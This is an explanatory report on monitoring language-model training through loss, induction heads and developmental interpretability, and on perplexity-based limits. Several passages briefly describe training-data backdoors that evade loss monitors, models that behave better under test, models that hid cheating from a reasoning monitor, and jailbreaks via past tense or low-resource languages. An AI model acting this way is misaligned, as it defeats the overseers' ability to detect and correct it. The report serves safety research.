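# Monitoring language model training for early signs of unexpected capabilities, memorized text and implanted behaviours

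## What can be measured while a language model trains

Training-time monitoring means measuring a language model while it is still learning, instead of waiting to test the finished model. Developers already do a little of this. They can forecast a model's final loss (its average prediction error) from its size and computing budget, and *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they use the forecast to flag a run that drifts off course. More ambitiously, monitoring could catch something nobody was looking for: an ability the model has picked up, a passage of training text it can now recite, or a behaviour that an outsider planted in the data. Whether that is realistic depends a good deal on what can be measured during training.

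### Prediction, loss and checkpoints

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which uses an enormous body of text. The weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes, start out random. The model predicts each token of a sequence from the ones before it. The training program then computes how far off the predictions were and adjusts the weights to make that sequence slightly more probable. Developers don't program in particular abilities, so any grammar or chemistry the model learns during pretraining comes from learning to predict text.

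In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. Raschka (2026) proposes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that, roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it.

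During training, the developer periodically saves a complete copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Developers first saved checkpoints to recover from crashes, but anyone who has them can also go back and take measurements that nobody had thought of at the time. Much of the research uses Pythia, a family of open language models whose makers published the training data and 154 checkpoints for each model.

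The basic measurement is the per-token loss. If xₜ is the token that actually came next, the loss on it is

ℓₜ = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave that token in that context. A model that put all its probability on the right token scores 0. Probability one half costs 0.69, and one chance in 3,000 costs about 8. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Greene uses base 2 instead and gets bits (a nat is about 1.44 of them), which has the advantage of a concrete reading: the loss is then the shortest code with which one could send that token to somebody who has the same model. Better prediction and better compression come to the same thing.

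Total loss is the average per-token loss over a large body of text, L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n. Raschka uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The total loss averages this with the losses for every other target token. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential, exp(L), so a total loss of 0.9 is a perplexity of about 2.5. Very roughly, the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from two and a half equally likely options.

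In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published perplexity scores for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text (text kept out of training), which OpenAI took from its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a common yardstick for safety standards. However, it is only a partial measure. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training, which these scores do not cover. The post also warns against comparing scores across model families, since they depend on how each developer splits text into tokens and on which data it uses. This comparison problem mostly goes away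 within a single training run, because the tokens stay the same and the developer can measure every checkpoint on one fixed collection of texts, called a probe set.

### Why an average can miss an event

Suppose that over some stretch of training 0.01% of tokens go from a loss of 8 nats to a loss of 1, and nothing else changes. For those tokens the difference is huge: the model used to give the right answer one chance in 3,000, and now gives it better than one in three. The total loss falls by

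0.0001 × (8 − 1) = 0.0007

so a run standing at 2.0000 would now stand at 1.9993. To get a sense of how small that is, take the trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted to OpenAI's series, a fall of about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. At that pace 0.0007 is less than two weeks of ordinary progress. (The texts differ, so the comparison is only good for scale.) Nor would the figure be informative if someone did notice it, because a uniform improvement of 0.0007 on every token, which means nothing in particular, produces exactly the same reading. Losses can also rise on some tokens while they fall on others, and then the average may not move at all.

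A developer can break the average loss down into the losses on individual tokens. A token-loss trajectory is the loss on one fixed token in its context, followed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and a developer can record as many of these as storage allows. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that these trajectories tend to drop in localized steps, at widely different times, even when the total loss looks smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) finds something similar by splitting the loss in a different way. A developer can also measure the model's components, either by scoring a component for a function that is already understood or by estimating how strongly the loss on a given text depends on that component (its susceptibility).

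### Induction heads

One well-known event was big enough to show in the average. It involved attention heads, the components of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of these, called induction heads, complete repetitions. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat on the mat".

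This procedure takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attaches to each token information about the token before it. The later one, the induction head, can then find the position whose *preceding* token matches the current one, and copy the token at that position. A model with a single layer cannot normally do this. The procedure works for any A and B, including random strings that never occurred in training, so it is not a stored table of common phrases.

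Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to see when induction heads appear and what changes with them. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has already read in the current text, by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th. This gap was under 0.15 nats early on, rose to about 0.4 somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there for the rest of the run, at nearly the same value across models of very different size. (A gap of 0.4 nats means that the right token gets about one and a half times the probability late in the text that it gets near the start, taking a geometric average.) For the large models, this window was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the total loss curve, which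 otherwise flattens steadily, fell more steeply for a while, forming a small bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues could tell what the bump consisted of only by looking at individual tokens. They compared the model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump. The model splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens, and its loss on the last of them, "leys", fell sharply because the name had appeared earlier in the passage. Its loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose. Both earlier cases of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley", so the model now predicted "Dursley" again. Someone who saw these two changes together could have made a decent guess at what had happened, which total loss alone would not have allowed. The team also recorded the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different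 text, at every snapshot and reduced the results to two dimensions. In the resulting plot, the path of training turns abruptly at the bump.

The evidence that induction heads explain the jump in in-context learning is quite strong for small models but correlational for large ones. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same coincidence in a small synthetic task, where a model that had been guessing between the two labels in its context suddenly reached near-perfect accuracy as the heads formed. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments and in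 some cases only about 15 snapshots. They concede that a common cause, such as the model first learning to make its layers work together, might have produced both the heads and other mechanisms.

### What a monitor might catch, and how early

Induction heads are a broad capability. Narrower capabilities should show up as a fall in loss on texts that require the same skill, such as doing sums or rhyming, wherever those texts occur. Memorization should instead push the loss on one particular passage towards zero while the loss on comparable passages does not change. Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization by giving the model 32 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produces the next 32 exactly. The chance of sampling a given continuation is exp(−sum of its token losses), so with an average loss of 1 nat per token the chance of getting all 32 right is about one in 80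 trillion, and with an average of 0.02 it is better than even. Biderman and colleagues hope that a developer who saw that a model was on course to memorize sensitive material could change the data before it did so.

An implanted behaviour is one that somebody other than the developer puts into the model through its training data. It is often a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when a particular trigger phrase does. Implanted behaviours seem the hardest target to detect from loss. Ordinary text lacks the trigger, so the loss on it may not change, and the loss on a probe set can reflect the behaviour only if the set happens to contain something close to the trigger.

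All three targets are harder to detect when they are unanticipated, meaning that no test for them existed beforehand. Not knowing *when* a model will learn to add three-digit numbers is easier to handle, since a developer can give every checkpoint an addition test. OpenAI's figures illustrate the harder case, in which nobody knows what to test for. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, models began solving long-open mathematical problems at a total loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 that people cannot yet test. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on that scale. Even with a perfect alarm, the developer would know only that something had changed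 and would still have to find out what, perhaps by reading through the affected tokens as Olsson and colleagues did.

Much of the disagreement about monitoring is about timing. A *retrospective match* is the discovery, after training, that a signal changed at the same time as a known event. The induction-head result is an example, because the team already knew about the heads from earlier work on small trained models and went back through the snapshots to find when they formed. *Prompt detection* means noticing a transition soon after it begins, while training is still under way, so the developer can pause, run tests or return to an earlier checkpoint. *Advance warning* requires a signal that changes before anyone could observe the capability or behaviour itself.

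It is easy to mistake a signal that detects a capability as it emerges for one that forecasts it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, identical except for their random starting point, and recorded when each became able to copy repeated sequences. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe then compared two alarms. The first went off when the training loss crossed a threshold, which Howe chose in hindsight to make this alarm perform as well as possible. The second went off when the previous-token head formed. Both ranked the 30 runs from earliest to latest with a rank correlation of 0.977, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only correlations. But the median warning was 50 steps for the loss alarm and 975 steps, about 15% of the training run, for the previous-token head. In the worst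 run, the loss alarm came 25 steps after the event. Howe calls the loss rule a "nowcast".

This does not settle the matter, because Howe knew in advance both the capability and the component that precedes it. The experiment therefore concerns only timing and has no bearing on capabilities that nobody has thought to test for. Published checkpoints are also usually too far apart to measure how long before the capability the component appears. In the Pythia models Howe examined, the previous-token head was present at 1.07 billion tokens but copying was not, and both were present at the next checkpoint measured, around 2.1 billion. For OLMo-2, another open family, the corresponding checkpoints were at 1 billion and 21 billion tokens. In both families the order of events is clear, but the checkpoints don't show how much warning the component gave.

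Researchers disagree about where safety effort should go. Biderman and colleagues and Kendiukhov (*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, 2025) want researchers to study how a model's internal structure forms, in the hope of catching the precursors of unsafe behaviour. Researchers whose views are closer to Pachocki's favour tracking total loss and testing capabilities at checkpoints. Others think the effort would do more good elsewhere, for instance in safeguards that developers can add after pretraining.

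## The case for monitoring how internal structure forms

The most developed version of this case comes from Timaeus, a nonprofit that Jesse Hoogland, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and colleagues founded in October 2023. A few months earlier, in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) had proposed studying a neural network the way an embryologist studies an animal, by following the changes that build it. Hoogland explained one reason in *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A finished model has billions of weights, but if far fewer changes produced it, researchers could try to understand those changes instead.

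Monitoring how internal structure forms matters for safety because good behaviour in training can have more than one cause. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and then behave differently in situations the data did not cover. A test reveals the difference only if it includes such a situation. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, starts from the same problem and calls for "levers of control" over learning.

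Biderman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by criticising how the field works. They accuse AI developers of trying to "fix it in post", as film crews do when they leave mistakes for the editors. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the underlying bias in place. Safety fine-tuning can be similarly shallow. People have got around it by asking for forbidden things in the past tense or in a language with little training text, and further training on harmless data can weaken it. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a behaviour developed, and they would judge progress by three increasingly hard abilities. The first is predicting a property of the model before training ends, which so far is routine only for loss. The second is intervening when a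 run is going wrong, and the third is designing training so that it reliably produces the desired properties.

Neither group sets it out quite this way, but the case for monitoring comes down to five steps.

### 1. Structure forms in transitions

A developmental transition is a stretch of training, usually short, in which a model's internal structure or behaviour changes markedly. Timaeus expects transitions because of singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many different settings of the weights produce the same output. The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. Each candidate solution gets a score, called its free energy, of approximately

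F = n·ℓ + λ·ln n

where n is the number of training samples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of its effective complexity. The learner puts most of its probability on the solution with the lowest F. Since n grows much faster than ln n, complexity counts for less and less as data accumulate.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one, but its LLC is 100 higher. The simple solution is more probable until n / ln n reaches 100 / 0.01 = 10,000, at about 117,000 samples. Around that point, ignoring smaller terms in the formula, the odds go from ten to one for the simple solution to ten to one against it within about 500 samples. So the theory predicts a sudden switch even though the data arrive at a constant rate.

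Murfet distinguishes this ordinary kind of transition, in which the loss falls but the model becomes more complex, from a second kind, in which complexity falls while the loss stays the same. An example of the second kind is grokking, where a network that has memorized its training examples learns a general rule much later. The second kind matters for monitoring because it would not show up in the training loss.

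The theory's main weakness is that real training isn't Bayesian. Training adjusts a single model to reduce its loss, and Hoogland and colleagues concede that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle. They still conjecture that most of the abrupt changes seen in training are transitions in the theory's sense, because the same loss surface governs both training and Bayesian learning. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the agenda favourably, called the relation between the two one of the theory's "key missing pieces". Small models provide some support for the conjecture. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their context. These models approached a simple general solution before moving to a complex memorized one, which is the order the formula would suggest.

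Hoogland and colleagues listed ways their agenda could fail, and two apply here. Transitions could be too rare, with induction heads forming in one but almost everything else building up gradually, or so frequent that nobody can pick out the ones that matter. The most direct evidence on this comes from following individual tokens, discussed under "Whether tokens are learned gradually or in steps".

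John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the case for the agenda was stronger than presented. He argued that when a model changes slowly, people watching it can extrapolate and have plenty of notice, but extrapolation breaks down at a transition. On this view, transitions would deserve attention even if most structure formed gradually. However, slow change gives notice only to people who are measuring what changes, and quite possibly nobody is measuring an unanticipated capability.

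### 2. Transitions leave measurable traces

A monitor is useful only if a transition shows up in some measurement, preferably sooner than in ordinary test scores. Replying to a question about the 2023 agenda, Murfet described training and test performance as lagging indicators. In a toy model, the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way, but Murfet did not know whether this was early enough to catch structure when it starts to form. In the terms used above, Murfet hoped for prompt detection and left open whether advance warning is possible.

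Large models make this harder. In the interview, Murfet said that "nobody really expects to see hundreds of very clear step changes" in their loss curves or other measurements. The training of a large model looks fairly homogeneous from outside, so a monitor would have to examine particular components and kinds of text.

A trace can also mislead. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features in a network, produce plausible features even when the network is untrained and its weights are random. They also note that neurons that respond to only one class of input looked like a promising way to understand networks, until other researchers found that these neurons hurt performance and were left over from early training. The best check is to interfere with the structure and see how the behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues, whose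 work the paper cites, did this by changing when a language model developed internal syntactic structure, and confirmed that this structure brought on a later jump in grammatical ability.

This step would be false if the measurements changed no earlier than the loss on well-chosen texts, or if they changed just as much when nothing important was happening. "What susceptibilities and learning coefficients add to the loss" discusses both possibilities.

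### 3. The traces need no list of feared behaviours

Researchers could detect a sudden change in a model's internal structure without having guessed its function, whereas an evaluation suite contains only tests that somebody thought of. This ability to detect unanticipated changes is probably the most attractive part of the agenda. In a February 2024 progress report, Timaeus described combining LLC estimates with a method that reduces a model's path through training to a few dimensions. It considered the results "some evidence" that researchers might eventually discover capabilities automatically, without choosing each test by hand.

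In the more modest version of the plan, the monitor would detect when structure changes, locate the change in a subset of the weights and relate it to what the model already contains. Evaluators would still need to test the model, but they would know when and where to look. This depends on the change being reasonably local. Hoogland and colleagues note that the plan could also fail if many transitions involve most of the model, because researchers would then have to interpret the whole network again each time. They thought this fairly unlikely, partly because earlier experiments had trained networks to excellent performance while restricting learning to a very small subspace of the weights.

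A more basic difficulty is that developers always have to measure a model on some text, so internal measurements may miss a backdoor for the same reason the loss does. Developers no longer need a list of feared behaviours, but they still need sufficiently varied texts, which are much easier to supply for broad capabilities than for backdoors (see "Whether implanted behaviours leave a trace in training").

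### 4. A behaviour is easier to catch as it forms

A finished model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave better during tests. Hoogland and colleagues therefore name deception and awareness of the training environment among the things interpretability should detect. If the relevant structure forms before the model can hide it, a developer who looks early can detect it more easily. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an outside summary of the field, describes the aim as predicting when dangerous capabilities emerge and preventing deceptiveness "as early as possible".

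Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a possibility that involves no deception. The simple solution in the formula above could be a crude version of the behaviour the developer wanted, and the complex one the intended behaviour itself. Training could then settle on the crude version for a long time, even if unlimited data would uniquely specify the right behaviour. Murfet compares this to the Windrush scandal, in which British officials applied a simple documentation rule to people the state had earlier invited to settle without papers, and deported some of them, though nobody had intended that policy. A model with such a shortcut might pass nearly every test, because the shortcut gives the right answer on nearly every input.

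The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, gave a real example of an error he hoped instruments could detect during training. While training Claude 4, Anthropic accidentally left out a dataset meant to teach the model how to respond to harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives the model), and the model learned to follow them. However, Anthropic found the problem with ordinary behavioural tests. It had also anticipated the problem, since it had built a dataset to address it, so the example supports behavioural testing at least as strongly as it supports monitoring.

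This step fails if the dangerous behaviours form late, when the model is already capable enough to hide them, or if they arise from harmless pieces that formed separately. Reinforcement learning makes late formation a serious concern. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it poses extra problems for their approach, because the model's own actions determine which data it learns from next and its abilities can increase suddenly. A monitor that covered only pretraining would miss this stage. "Detecting a transition while training is still running" covers how quickly one can recognize a transition in a live run.

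### 5. Intervention is cheaper early

A developer who notices a problem a tenth of the way through a run can return to a checkpoint, change the data and repeat little of the training. If the problem is found only at the end, the developer has to repeat most of the run or apply the kind of patch that Biderman and colleagues criticize. In the Claude 4 case, Anthropic patched the model instead of retraining it, and Labenz guessed that the reason was the computing budget or the launch schedule.

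Murfet draws an analogy with morphogens, substances that steer an embryo's development and whose effect depends on when they arrive. Researchers would trace an unwanted behaviour back to the pattern in the data that produced it, and change that pattern at the right moment. Murfet doesn't think it would be enough to add some examples of good behaviour at step 12,000 and hope they work. *Patterning* (2026) describes early experiments of this sort, in which researchers retrained small language models on modified datasets to stunt one structure or grow another, and measured both the intended effects and the side effects.

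Separate evidence suggests that early data matter. *Thousand-dimensional structure*, by David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution (2026), cites work by Minder and colleagues, who wrote the intended assistant character into 10% of the pretraining documents of models with a billion parameters. This worked better than introducing it in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. But the researchers chose that data mixture in advance, not in response to an alarm, so a developer could copy the method without monitoring anything. The same review also cites a successful late intervention. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed a small amount of data about traits such as honesty into reinforcement learning, and results improved on 44 of 53 alignment tests unlike the training data. Early intervention therefore seems useful, but the case that intervention has to be early is weaker than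 the morphogen analogy suggests.

Africa and Irving also warn about using a measurement as a training target. When researchers trained models against a monitor that read their written reasoning, the models kept cheating but learned to hide it. A developer who repeatedly adjusted training until an internal alarm stopped going off might run into the same problem. The step would also fail if later training undid early corrections, or if false alarms stopped expensive runs too often. The section "What monitoring would cost at frontier scale" covers the expense.

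### How common are transitions?

When Timaeus launched, its founders said the strongest critique they knew concerned the first step. Transitions do occur in neural network training, but nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment work. The founders answered that the agenda would be a good investment if many important structures form in transitions, and that finding out whether they do was one of their top priorities. They planned to start with small systems, where they could show definitively that transitions exist, because simple measurements might miss them in larger ones.

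Four months later, Timaeus was more confident. It had found hidden transitions in a language model with 3 million parameters and in a still smaller regression model. It now expected "enough important structure" to form in discrete stages for the approach to be viable, though it still did not expect all structure to form this way. Timaeus also revised its claim. The transitions were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps" (ordinary training steps), so it began calling them developmental stages.

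The broader definition was a reasonable response to the data, and it makes transitions easier to find, but it also makes them less useful as warnings. If a stage can unfold slowly, Wentworth's argument about sudden change no longer applies to it, and it is harder to say when a monitor should raise an alert.

### What has changed since 2023

Timaeus has gradually made transitions less central to its case. In its review of 2024, it reported that its techniques now worked on models with billions of parameters, and that LLC estimates could reveal stage boundaries that the loss does not show. It stated that the scientific results did not establish whether the methods would scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or whether they would make anyone safer. By then it divided its work into "reading" (interpreting a model's structure) and "writing" (shaping that structure through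 data), and noted that one can use singular learning theory for interpretability without studying development. The 2025 position paper likewise concentrates on how data shape structure and how structure determines behaviour in new situations.

The review also set ambitious targets for 2025, aiming for models with tens and possibly hundreds of billions of parameters, and for concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. Related work has continued on smaller models, including *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026).

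In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution, which treats singular learning theory as one bet among several, "all of which could fail". Its founders expect the theory might supply the knobs (knowledge of when to intervene) but not the settings, which would have to come from research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors. This is a narrower aim than the 2023 ideal of detecting the formation of misaligned values and preventing it or aborting the run.

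Money is no longer the main constraint. Timaeus started with about $145,000, and in August 2026 its successor, Resolution, reported a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with $52 million of it conditional on hiring and computing needs. But Resolution rules out large training runs in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, so testing these methods on a frontier model during training would need the cooperation of a company that is building one.

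## The case for tracking total loss and testing capabilities at checkpoints

Companies that train frontier models already have two simpler ways to monitor training. They record total loss throughout a run, and they can run capability tests on any checkpoint. People who favour relying on these methods argue that a developer can compute the loss without understanding a model's internals, and that whoever decides whether training continues can understand a test result. They can hold this view and still accept that internal structure matters.

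Much of the recent argument about this took place between OpenAI and Anthropic in November and December 2026. They were mainly discussing how to slow AI development across the industry. A metric has to do more for that purpose than for monitoring a single run, so some of the objections matter less here.

### Loss for when, tests for what

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, meaning lower loss. If that is right, developers can tell roughly when to expect a new ability even if they can't guess what it will be. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, adds that benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, that loss is less prone to this, and that developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

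OpenAI measures loss on its own code because it knows the models haven't trained on it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on how that model was built, quotes OpenAI staff who called the internal codebase their best held-out text and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). On the current version of this measure, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Raschka is fascinated by how well the numbers still track the models' perceived performance in real use.

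Pachocki writes of the abilities expected between 0.68 and 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki also expects that in this range models will become more aware of being tested and current methods of auditing them will work less well. Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", under which developers would commit not to cross a certain level, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

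In a single run, a developer could apply this by picking a loss at which to expect new capabilities, preparing additional tests before the run gets there, and closely examining the checkpoints around that point. This plan assumes that a large model passing through a loss of 0.75 is about as capable as a smaller model that finished at 0.75. Some evidence supports the assumption, since perplexity is a better predictor of language models' behaviour than their size or training computation. ("Whether rising likelihood precedes a jump in benchmark scores" discusses whether particular abilities have their own loss thresholds.) However, developers usually shrink the training updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. A checkpoint from the middle can therefore look weaker than it would after training with shrinking updates.

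### How fast the loss is falling

A warning level is more useful if one can estimate when a model will reach it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out the unreleased model. The first line is the slow decline of about 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

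At the newer rate, a developer whose best model stood at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with about seventeen months at the older rate.

The factor of seven is fairly uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The break may also have a mundane explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep stretch partly reflects accumulated research taking effect together, and one shouldn't extrapolate it very far. gw doesn't claim to know that this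 is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

Anthropic's figures fit that explanation reasonably well. In the series that 机器之心 reproduces, loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Loss falls about twice as fast in the second period, though this is a crude comparison of endpoints. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a smaller acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's unusually flat curve before 2026.

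Some of that flatness could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the published series may not correct for this. Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then covers more text and is harder to predict, so GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859 on the old tokens. That 0.045 difference equals about two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has separately worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

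Tokenizers cause more trouble when companies compare models with one another. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token, so a naive common limit would make its models look closer to the line. The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes B in the text:

loss per byte = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / B

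If one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 nats per token, and another splits it into 320 tokens with an average of 0.625, both have a total loss of 200 nats, or 0.2 nats per byte. OpenAI employees responded to the objection by saying that adjusting for differences in tokenization was not hard. They seem to be right, provided the companies also agree on the text.

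### Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

A more serious problem is that loss leaves out much of what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning can then make the model much more capable while the loss stays put. Kaplan shows this by setting loss beside an index of general capability:

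| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses come from different texts, so they can be compared only within each company. The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine many benchmarks into a single score per model. The scores here come from Anthropic's internal version, which adds many other benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, these scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

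GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A fall in loss is therefore a reason to run capability tests, but a flat loss doesn't justify skipping them.

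The number of points gained for a given fall in loss also varies among recent models. In 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while its loss fell by only 0.002. The unreleased November model gained 6.9 points over Fable 5.2, but its loss fell by 0.012.

The two measures have also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on capability metrics sped up around when reasoning models arrived, as developers were expanding reinforcement learning and letting models write out more reasoning. One index, built from a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in that period. When it started falling quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching change in trend.

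Techkoll describes a possible explanation that METR researchers offered on 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they predict one token and in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Loss measures the first, while benchmark scores depend on both. If OpenAI's progress came first from better use of long answers and later from better prediction, the capability indices could rise fairly steadily while the loss curve bent. This remains a hypothesis, and METR published it as a research note, with less review than its reports.

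Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tried to measure how much progress loss misses. The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying base model, corrected for tokenizers, and fitted

capability score = a + b × (base-model loss) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, which gives the improvement over time among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which is some evidence against the concern that code is misleading because recent models train on more of it.

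Loss tracks capability quite well, but roughly half of the progress in these models would have happened even if loss had stayed constant. Ivanov is not sure that this figure applies to the leading closed models. The share would probably be higher if a cap on loss led every company to put its effort into post-training.

### Gaming the number

A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss on any text with a Z would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect subtler versions. Kaplan's examples, as reported by 机器之心, include changing how the size of the updates shrinks at the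 end of training and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data.

Such tricks cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look weaker on a capability index costs more, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie about the scores. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, short of deliberate sabotage.

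Larsen and colleagues, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, support even a simple cap on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model some extra training to bring out abilities the company may have hidden. They prefer other ways of slowing AI development, partly because companies would keep discovering better training methods under a cap, and capabilities could jump if someone then lifted or broke it.

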